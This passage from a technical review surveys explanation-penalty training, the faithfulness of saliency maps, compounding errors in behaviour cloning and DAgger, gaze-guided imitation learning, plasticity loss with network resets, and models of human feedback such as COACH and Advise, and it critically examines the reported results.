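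- The model should give the right answer when it receives only the relevant objects.
- It should give all answers equal probability when it receives only the irrelevant objects.
- Its gradients on irrelevant objects should be close to zero.
- Its gradients over all objects should follow the same pattern as the human scores.

The table shows accuracy on questions whose usual answers differ from those in training, in per cent.

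| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with objects hidden at random | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS did worse with random annotations than training on labels only, so its gains depend on which features are marked. However, neither HINT nor SCR was significantly better than the best training without annotations on any of the three data sets, so Shrestha and colleagues' criticism of those two methods still holds.

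Ying and colleagues also tested the terms separately on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated pictures and annotations. The penalty on irrelevant gradients, which is closest to the one by Ross and colleagues, reached 38.9% accuracy. That is no better than hiding objects at random, which requires no annotations. Matching the pattern of the gradients reached 41.6%. This term ignores the overall size of the gradients, so it avoids the objection that nobody knows how large they should be. An invariance penalty, which compared the model's outputs with and without some of the irrelevant objects, made the outputs more stable, but accuracy was 35.9%, slightly below training on labels only.

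A second reply is that the input is often wrong. The models in these experiments receive a list of objects from a detection program instead of the picture itself, and the program misses or misnames many objects. Reich and Schultz found that only 30% of their training questions from GQA came with all the objects needed for the answer. If the question is about a cow and the program has called the cow something else, an annotation that points to the cow trains the model to rely on false information.

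They corrected the training inputs and tested the models on questions for which the detection program had found everything. When the usual answers differed from those in training, VisFIS scored 68.8%, against 62.5% for a model trained on the same corrected inputs without VisFIS. With uncorrected training inputs, VisFIS improved accuracy on these questions by only 1.7 points. Correcting the inputs changed HINT's effect from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6.

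GQA's annotations are exact because a program generated the questions from descriptions of the pictures. VQA-HAT's annotations come from people who sharpened the parts of a blurred picture that they needed to see. The corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT. Reich and Schultz could not establish why, because VQA-HAT also has much sparser object labels and questions that depend more on common sense. The strongest results for these penalties therefore come from annotations that are more precise than the ones people usually give.

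### Better explanations without better models

Researchers often take a saliency map that highlights the right region as a sign that a model will work on new data. Viviano and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the ill patients came from one of two X-ray collections, and in the test set 90% came from the other. A circular mask marked the edges of each image as irrelevant. The other task was to detect pneumonia. The confound was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and boxes marked the diseased areas.

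The table gives two measures for each task. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap compares the regions with the largest gradients to the regions marked as relevant, and 1 is a perfect match. ActDiff is an invariance penalty that discourages the network's internal values from changing when a program shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region. The last row shows a network trained only on shuffled images, with no penalty.

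| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty by Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The penalty by Ross and colleagues did not help in either task and did worse than labels alone in the first. GradMask did better, perhaps in part because a model can't reduce its penalty by becoming less certain. In both the heart and pneumonia tasks, the model with the highest AUC had a lower overlap than the one trained on labels only. On an artificial data set with a confound in one corner, by contrast, overlap and AUC had risen together.

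Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor performance on new data may not always be caused by a particular part of the image. For example, if one hospital's equipment changes the contrast of the whole image, the confound is also inside the relevant region, so no box can exclude it. Their data sets were small and the shifts between training and test were severe, so the results may be better with larger data sets and milder shifts. When the training and test sets matched, neither gradient penalty changed the AUC by more than 0.01, but ActDiff lowered it from 0.93 to 0.63 for the heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

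Ying and colleagues call a saliency map plausible if it agrees with a person's marks, and faithful if it shows what the model relies on. They examined four million answers to questions about computer-generated pictures. When explanations were most faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the explanation was highly plausible and about 12.5% if it was highly implausible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it suggests why a penalty that makes explanations more plausible might not improve the answers.

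*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs. An explanation term brought the network's heatmaps closer to the areas experts had marked, while accuracy on held-out images stayed about the same. Those images may share any confound in the training data, so the similar accuracy doesn't show whether the network changed what it relies on.

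Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, designed a test that separates these possibilities. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three confounds to the training set: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the models on pictures with random confounds. They also showed the models pictures containing only the clothing or only the confound, to measure directly what each model relied on.

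The explanation penalties raised accuracy on the pictures with random confounds by at most 1.6 percentage points on average. Training on extra copies showing only the clothing, a method closer to the extra training examples of Zaidan and colleagues, raised it by up to 4.8 points. For each method, the researchers reported the penalty weight that did best on the same test, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. Accuracy improved most clearly where the confound was strong. The copies worked well against the square and the strongest background confound but less reliably against the tint, because removing the background leaves the tint on the clothing.

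The penalties had a larger effect on the explanations, raising the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. Most of this improvement appeared in explanations based on gradients, which the penalties act on. Methods such as LIME, which alter parts of the picture and observe the output, showed a weaker and less consistent change. This is the pattern to expect if training flattens the slope at the observed values more than it reduces the model's reliance on the confound.

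In one case, where the coloured square was strongly linked to the label, the combined VisFIS terms raised accuracy, made the model rely more on the clothing and moved the attributions onto it. But the explanations became less faithful, apparently because the attributions had shifted more than the model's behaviour. A developer who checked only the saliency maps would have overestimated how far the model had stopped using the square.

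## Independent data, and learners whose actions choose their data

An explanation penalty acts only on the frames a trainer has annotated, but the developer wants the model to ignore the dashboard light in every frame. With independent data, there is good reason to expect this. Suppose the trainer marks the light as irrelevant in 500 frames drawn at random from a large set of recordings. A situation that makes up 1% of the recordings, such as braking in heavy rain, will appear in about five of those frames, and the chance that it appears in none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The developer can then draw another 500 frames at random and check whether the model ignores the light there too. If it does, it will probably ignore the light in the remaining recordings, because they come from the same source.

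Independence also stops one mistake from causing another. When a classifier mislabels a frame, the mistake doesn't change the next frame. A model with an error rate of 0.001 therefore averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 frames.

A driving agent has neither advantage, because its actions determine which frames it sees. If a trainer annotates frames early in training, when the agent rarely gets past the first junction, all the annotations will concern that junction. As the agent improves, it will reach a roundabout and a level crossing that appear in neither the annotated frames nor the frames held back for testing, so a test that was accurate for the early policy may be badly wrong for the later one.

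The same thing happens when an agent learns by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. from an expert's play. The program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get away from one. If the expert had also marked the obstacles as relevant, there would still have been no marks for situations where the character was stuck.

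### How small errors grow

The simplest way to copy an expert is behaviour cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the classifier's errors can lower performance by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length.

Let the task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t in the states the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all steps. The argument then runs as follows:

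1. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert would. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After that mistake, the learner may be in states that the recordings don't contain. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, T − t + 1 steps in all, while the expert would have paid nothing.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1), which is no more than T Σₜ εₜ = εT².

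With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. The learner reaches the bound if all its errors fall on the first step. It then has a 0.1 probability of error on that step, an average of 0.001 over the 100 steps, and each error spoils the whole task. If the errors are spread evenly, the total is about 5. Many real mistakes do much less harm. For example, a car that drifts towards the kerb can usually steer back.

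### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task with this policy.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each state the learner visited.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

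In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so a poor policy does not fill the data set with useless states. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee depends on u, the largest extra cost of taking one wrong action and then letting the expert take over. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the extra cost of the best policy is at most uTε′ plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε′ is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen kind achieves over all the states collected. If ε′ is 0.001 and the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 1, the main term is 0.1 for 100 steps. If one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u may be 100, and the main term is 10 again.

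DAgger requires an expert who can label the learner's states and could recover from the learner's mistakes. It also requires that a single policy can do well on all the collected states. Finally, the training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger in a racing game, collecting about 1,000 frames per round on a track with no barriers. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more of the expert's laps, since the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, in which the program read a word letter by letter and used its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. It raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of each input depended on the program's own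 output, so its mistakes had less influence on its later inputs.

Adding explanations to DAgger would give the trainer more work. Twenty rounds in the racing game produce about 20,000 steering labels. If the trainer also drew a box on every frame, at five seconds each, that would add about 28 hours. An explanation penalty can work with fewer marks, but the trainer would still have to annotate some frames from each round, because the earlier marks come from states that earlier policies reached. Even without explanations, *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists the high cost of running such methods as a drawback. An expert also can't always give the labels safely, for example when doing so means taking the wheel in a dangerous situation that the learner has caused.

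### When compounding is mild and when it is severe

Later work shows that behaviour cloning is sometimes much better than the bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss (cross-entropy). They assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that one policy serves for every step. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total cost grows in proportion to T, not T². This is consistent with the earlier bound because that bound takes the error rate per step as given, while the new analysis limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere along a demonstration. Without further assumptions about the kind of policy, asking the expert for more labels during training cannot improve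 on this rate.

Behaviour cloning can do worse when these assumptions do not hold. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, behaviour cloning's shortfall grew strongly with task length, and DAgger's grew less. The paper suggests this happened mainly because the learner could not represent the expert's policy, rather than because it had too few demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the expert's recorded actions are noisy, any method that learns only from recordings depends exponentially on task length in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a similar result for continuous actions, such as steering angles, where changing the training procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth.

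Human drivers steer continuously, make mistakes and know things the camera does not show, so developers who train systems on human behaviour can't count on the favourable case. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that robot developers commonly reduce the number of decisions by having the robot carry out several actions before it looks again.

### The light on the dashboard

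Behaviour cloning can also fail through causal confusion, where the learner relies on a confound such as the dashboard light. The learner can then have a very low error rate and still be useless.

Suppose a 1,000-frame recording shows a driver braking for 50 frames at each of two stop signs. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, when the light is still on. Those four errors give an accuracy of 99.6%, and the rule will do about as well on other recordings of the same driver. But when the program drives the car itself, the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on, so the program never brakes and the car runs both stop signs.

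De Haan and colleagues compared this program with one that drove well without seeing the dashboard. They regard doing worse with more information as a telltale sign of causal confusion. They produced the effect in Atari games by printing a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, a network trained on these pictures predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings better than one trained on the ordinary pictures, but it scored fewer points when it played.

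They found the same pattern in earlier results from a realistic driving game, where only one of two networks also received the car's past positions. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert's actions.

| Input | Perplexity on held-back recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

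A developer who chose between these networks by their predictions would have picked the one that crashed nearly twice as often. The problem persists in newer test environments. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated robot in a windy maze. The robot's compass reading depends partly on the wind, so a learner that relies on the compass turns into walls when the wind changes.

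De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to search for the true causes by trial. They train one network with many different masks, each hiding some features of the input. They either let the network act under different masks and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert about states in which the masks lead to different actions. With 30 features there are over a billion possible masks, so they estimate from a limited number of trials how much each feature helps. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen trials were enough to find the right mask. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

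A trainer who marks the dashboard light as irrelevant supplies one entry of such a mask without any trials. However, the features in the Atari experiments were numbers that another network had computed from the picture, so a person could not have marked them one by one.

### Using the expert's gaze

Drivers don't have time to draw boxes while they drive, but an eye tracker can record where they look. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) describes several earlier ways to use such recordings. AGIL (2018) processes each picture twice, once unchanged and once multiplied by a map of the person's gaze, which darkens everything the person ignored. It averages the two results before choosing an action. AGIL needs a gaze map even after training, when no person is watching, so another network has to predict one. CGL (2021) avoids this by using gaze only in the training loss. Its coverage-based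 term penalises the network for neglecting regions that the person looked at, but not for attending to other regions, so the network can still use the dashboard light.

GABRIL also uses gaze only during training, but it discourages activity outside the regions the person looked at as well. It first turns the recorded gaze points into a mask for each frame. If (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the gaze point in frame i, the mask before scaling is

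ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I), for j from −k to k

Here N is a bell-shaped spot centred on the gaze point, γ sets its width, and α and β are below 1. The mask combines the spot for the current gaze point with spots for earlier and later ones, which are fainter and wider the further away they are in time. In the Atari experiments α was 0.7, β was 0.99 and γ was 15, so a gaze point five frames away had a weight of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and a width parameter of only 15.8. The mask includes earlier points because people remember what they have just seen, and later points because people tend to look next at things that are about to matter. It builds up where the eyes rest for several frames and stays faint where they only sweep across. Finally, the program scales the mask to lie between 0 and 1.

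### What the proposition assumes

The theory behind GABRIL divides whatever produces a picture into causal factors s, which a good driver needs, and confounds t. It assumes that gaze does not depend on the confounds:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

The "do" means that someone sets the factors to these values instead of observing them. If someone switched the dashboard light on or off and changed nothing else, the distribution of the driver's gaze g would have to stay the same.

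Let ψ be the part of the network that encodes the picture o, f the part that chooses an action from the encoding, and φ a function that computes the gaze mask g from the encoding, so that g = φ(ψ(o)). The proposition is that if φ is invertible, the policy is robust to the confounds. When φ is invertible, the encoding equals φ⁻¹(g), so the action equals f(φ⁻¹(g)) and depends only on gaze. Since gaze does not depend on the confounds, the action does not either.

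Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Even experts get distracted by confounds, and an encoding that contained only what is needed to reproduce the gaze would lack information needed to choose actions. A driver may look at a traffic light in the same way whether it is red or green, but has to act differently. If φ were invertible, the two pictures would have the same encoding and the policy could not tell them apart. Robustness alone is also not enough, since a policy that never moves the car is unaffected by the dashboard light but fails to drive.

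The researchers therefore use a simple φ that is not invertible. It takes the size of the activity at each location in the network's last convolutional layer, averages it over the channels, converts the result to a distribution with a softmax and enlarges it to the size of the picture. The training loss is

L = L_BC + λ (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

where L_BC is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss, N is the number of frames and M is the number of pixels in a mask. This is an explanation penalty that uses activity as its attribution and gaze as its annotation. The proposition motivates this loss but does not guarantee that it works.

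### What GABRIL achieved

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. They discarded episodes in which the person was distracted or performed poorly. For driving, they chose the ten tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion, and the data contain 20 demonstrations of each.

Each method's score is its improvement over behaviour cloning as a share of the cloning score, averaged over the 15 games. In the confounded games, the training pictures included a symbol for the previous action. GRIL predicts the person's gaze as well as the action. GMD and OREO both use dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. In GMD, gaze influences which parts are switched off, while OREO hides whole objects and doesn't use gaze.

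| Method | Improvement in ordinary games (%) | Improvement in confounded games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CGL | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| AGIL | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| GRIL | 5.2 | 12.8 |
| GMD | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| OREO | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| GABRIL with GMD | 22.7 | 32.7 |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that, on Atari, GABRIL's improvement over behaviour cloning was about 179% larger than the next best method's. This does not mean that scores rose by 179%, and the figure does not match the averages in the table. In the ordinary games, GABRIL only tied with OREO, which uses no gaze data. In the games with a planted confound, its improvement was about 51% larger than GMD's. If we leave out the dropout methods and compare GABRIL with GRIL, its improvement was 150% larger in the ordinary games and 112% larger in the confounded ones, still below 179%. The evidence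 for GABRIL is still good in the confounded games, where its lead is clearest and matters most.

The average also hides how much of the damage remains. The next table shows the scores in four games.

| Game | Cloning, ordinary | Cloning, confounded | GABRIL, confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,652 | 991 | 1,602 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 | 437 |
| RoadRunner | 13,118 | 9,177 | 9,166 |

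In Frostbite, GABRIL recovered over 90% of the performance lost to the confound. It recovered less than half in Qbert and DemonAttack, and none in RoadRunner. The test also made the assumption about gaze easier to satisfy. If the players did not have the symbol on their own screens, they could not have looked at it.

In the driving simulator, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new ones. The researchers report that this improvement was 76% larger than the next best method's, which implies that that method improved by a little under 5%. They trained only one model per method and left out OREO because it was slow to train, so this comparison is weaker than the one on Atari games.

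Recording gaze for every demonstration may not be necessary. In the two games examined, GABRIL still did reasonably well when only 20% of the data included gaze.

### Does the gaze itself help?

The GABRIL experiments did not compare real gaze with meaningless gaze, a type of comparison that has undermined several claims about explanations for classifiers. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) includes this comparison in a robot experiment. Twenty people operated a robot's arms by remote control while an eye tracker recorded where they looked in the robot's camera images. *GazeAct* then trained the robot's policy with a term that pulls its attention towards where the operator had looked. Over 18 tasks with 100 trials each, the success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

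On six of the tasks, they replaced the gaze with other targets for the robot's attention.

| Attention target | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5 |
| Every part of the picture equally | 49.5 |
| Centre of the picture | 55.5 |
| Output of a ready-made saliency program | 67.2 |
| Operators' real gaze | 73.5 |

The operators' gaze did best on every task, so it carries useful information. But the saliency program provided more than half of the improvement without any recordings of these operators. The result also depends heavily on the weight of the attention term. A weight of 0.001 gave 73.5%, 0.01 gave 58.0% (slightly below training without gaze), and 10 gave 38.0%. The 73.5% comes from the same trials used to compare weights, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

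It is less certain that gaze removed confounds here. Half of the trials included objects that were new, moved or changed in appearance. Gaze raised success by 10 percentage points in these trials and by 11 points in the unchanged ones. If gaze helped mainly by removing confounds, the gain should have been larger where the scene had changed. Gaze may instead have helped the robot learn more quickly which objects to handle.

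### What gaze leaves unsolved

A mask made from gaze cannot separate two things that are close together, so when a driver glances at the speedometer, the mask may well include the brake light next to it. A trainer using a mouse could exclude the light. People also notice things at the edge of their vision without looking at them. In the method of Prabhakar and colleagues, a program lists facts about a game, such as an enemy being close to the player, and multiplies the probability of each fact by the share of predicted gaze that falls on the objects involved. Facts about an enemy that the player saw only from the corner of an eye would receive little weight.

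Some confounds lie in the differences between frames, so no region of a single picture contains them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines learners that receive several recent frames, work out the previous action from them and repeat it. Repeating the previous action works well on recordings in which an action usually lasts for many frames. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that GABRIL is not designed for this problem.

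The gaze recordings also come from the expert's own states, so the extra loss trains the network to attend to the right places in those states, but not in states that only the learner reaches, such as Mario standing against a wall. DAgger could add those states, but the expert would then be watching the learner instead of acting. Spectators' gaze can still help. Pani and colleagues recorded the gaze of people watching demonstrations in a robot simulator, and training with it raised success from 57.9% to 69.6%. But those spectators were watching the task done properly, and they may look elsewhere when a learner is failing.

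All of these methods still have fixed labels, since the correct action in a state is whatever the expert did there. An agent that learns from rewards often has no fixed labels, because it trains on bootstrapped targets, which it computes partly from its own current estimates.

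## Fixed labels, and targets that move during learning

Suppose the driving agent brakes at the stop sign, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The bootstrapped target for braking is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the network's current estimates for the actions a′ available there. The target changes whenever the highest of those estimates changes.

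### One frame, two targets

In the earlier example, braking led to rewards of −1, 0 and 10, so its true value was 7.1 with γ = 0.9. Early in training, the estimates do not reflect the reward of 10. If the highest estimate in the next state is 2 and the estimate for braking is 0, the target for braking is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. If each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, the estimate for braking rises to 0.4.

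After some complete drives, the network's estimate for the next state reaches its true value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The target for braking is now −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and the next update moves the estimate from 0.4 to 3.75. The target has changed even though the frame, the action and the reward are the same as before. A classifier would have been trained on the label "brake" both times.

Many programs, including the one by Guan and colleagues, compute targets from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. This makes the targets steadier, but they still have to move because the first estimates are wrong.

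Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training would be non-stationary even without bootstrapping, because an improving policy changes both the states the agent reaches and the true Q-values. Bootstrapped targets add another source of change, which remains even if the policy stays fixed.

### Lasting effects of early training

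The effect of these changes is hard to isolate in an agent, because any intervention also alters which data the agent collects. Igl and colleagues therefore imitated these changes in a classifier. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, for 2,500 passes, altering the training data during the first 1,000 and using the full, correct data for the rest.

| Change during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error (%) | Final test error (%) |
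|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 14.8 |
| Wrong labels, drawn again on each pass | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| Wrong labels that stay the same until corrected | 0.20 | 19.2 |
| Few pictures at first, with more added gradually | 0.18 | 23.4 |

All the networks eventually fit the training pictures almost perfectly, but those that started with wrong labels or only part of the data did worse on new pictures. The wrong labels simulate errors in an agent's value estimates, and the growing data set simulates an agent gradually reaching new states. The growing data set did the most harm, so moving targets may not be the larger problem. But the experiment was not designed to separate the two effects, and it used no bootstrapped targets.

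Igl and colleagues' explanation is that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned, even when better ones are available. To test this, they varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Almost useless early features did little harm, while moderately useful ones clearly lowered the final accuracy. The dashboard light is also moderately useful. If the explanation holds for confounds too, the agent's reliance on the light may be harder to remove when the trainer objects late in training than at the start. But a trainer who objects early can annotate only the few states the agent has reached by then.

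Their remedy, ITER, regularly trains a new network to imitate the current one, then continues with the new one. The old network's outputs on the training data are good, so the new network can copy them without learning the features that produced them. In the photograph experiment, the new networks recovered the accuracy lost to the unsteady start. ITER also improved agents' scores on unfamiliar levels of several video games.

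Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a more severe effect in agents themselves. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After its first 100 steps of experience, they updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

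Poor data could have caused this, since a bad policy collects little useful experience. To check, they took the stored experience of another agent, which had failed because it made nine updates per step, and used it to train a new network from scratch. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them.

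Nikishin and colleagues therefore reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals but kept the stored experience. This raised the average score by 26% on 26 Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two learning methods on simulated robots. These averages cover only the middle half of the results. Deleting the stored experience as well made performance much worse. Guan and colleagues store human annotations in a similar way, so a reset does not have to erase them. A trainer's late objection could then shape the new layers from the start.

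### What resets repair

Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn from new data loss of plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by shifting each of the network's outputs by a random amount and training the network for a fixed number of steps to match the shifted values. Plasticity is the share of the error that this training removes:

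plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents on three simulated walking and running tasks and added random noise to what the agents observed or did. Resets improved the final scores on the two harder tasks, and they helped more as the observations got noisier. On the four-legged robot, in most runs that did no better than random actions, the network had lost nearly all its plasticity. On the easiest task, noise helped preserve plasticity, and networks with more plasticity scored slightly lower.

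Plasticity fell most early in training. In the worst case, however, the main problem was that the Q-values grew without settling. When a network overestimates the value of the next state, the target is too high, and training on it can raise the estimates further, which can't happen to a classifier with fixed labels.

Explanations of plasticity loss have changed since 2022. According to a survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have moved from blaming early overfitting to studying causes they can measure inside the network, such as units that no longer respond, growing weights and features that become too similar. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two mechanisms and a remedy for one of them, the weakening of the gradients that drive learning. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity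 in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, still consider the causes unclear, but they found that the amount of randomness in an agent's actions strongly affects how much plasticity it loses. The evidence that resets help is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they do.

### Judging an action against the agent's habits

Human feedback can change during training too. Suppose the Q-values at a stop sign are 2 for driving through, 5 for slowing down and 7 for stopping. A trainer may call slowing down "good" if the agent has always driven through, and "bad" if it normally stops.

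MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, model such judgements with the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its current policy from state s. If the agent nearly always drives through, V is about 2 and slowing down has an advantage of 3. If it nearly always stops, V is about 7 and slowing down has an advantage of −2. The advantage of stopping is then close to 0, so a trainer who follows this model gradually stops praising what the agent has learned.

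Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's judgement f to change the policy's parameters θ:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, repeated updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also applies later feedback to earlier actions. This doesn't bias the update, because the advantages of later actions average to zero under the current policy.

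Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, instead treat feedback as a direct label on the action. Their method, Advise, assumes that each "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" verdicts and the odds were even at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two "right" verdicts for braking, this is 0.94. The program combines this with what the agent has learned from rewards. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) gives the rule: multiply the two probabilities for each action, then rescale the products so that they sum to 1. If the agent's own experience gives braking a probability of only 0.3, the combined probability is

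(0.3 × 0.94) / (0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.06) = 0.87.

Advise tolerates occasional mistakes because they tend to cancel out, but a change in the trainer's standard is harder to correct. If slowing down earns five "right" verdicts while the agent is still reckless, the trainer must later call it "wrong" five times just to balance the evidence. COACH doesn't accumulate verdicts this way, but a program can't safely store COACH feedback and reuse it later, because each judgement refers to the policy at the time. Guan and colleagues reuse stored feedback, so they follow Griffith and colleagues in treating it as a verdict that stays valid as the policy changes.

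*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) raises another objection to COACH. COACH scales feedback by the gradient of the policy, which weakens the feedback when the policy is almost certain, so a trainer would struggle to correct behaviour the agent already strongly prefers. With two actions, the update to the chosen action's preference score is proportional to 1 − π(a | s), so it is fifty times smaller when the agent chooses that action 99% of the time than when it chooses it half the time. In their robot experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes the preference scores directly, which avoids this weakening.

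### How people give feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge a learner's actions relative to its past behaviour. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog either crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round it always took the detour, so every participant judged the same first step.

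| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before it, and to criticise it otherwise. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the policy, but the ratings only partly match the advantage. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is about zero, yet the mean rating was −18.3. The advantage model also predicts the harshest ratings for the dog that used to take the best route, but that dog's ratings were no harsher. Participants seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's habits and partly against the best route, so neither COACH nor Advise fully models their feedback.

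The task may also have encouraged comparisons, because participants first saw examples of bad, middling and good dogs. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier study in which trainers gave much the same feedback whether they believed the agent was learning or repeating a fixed performance.

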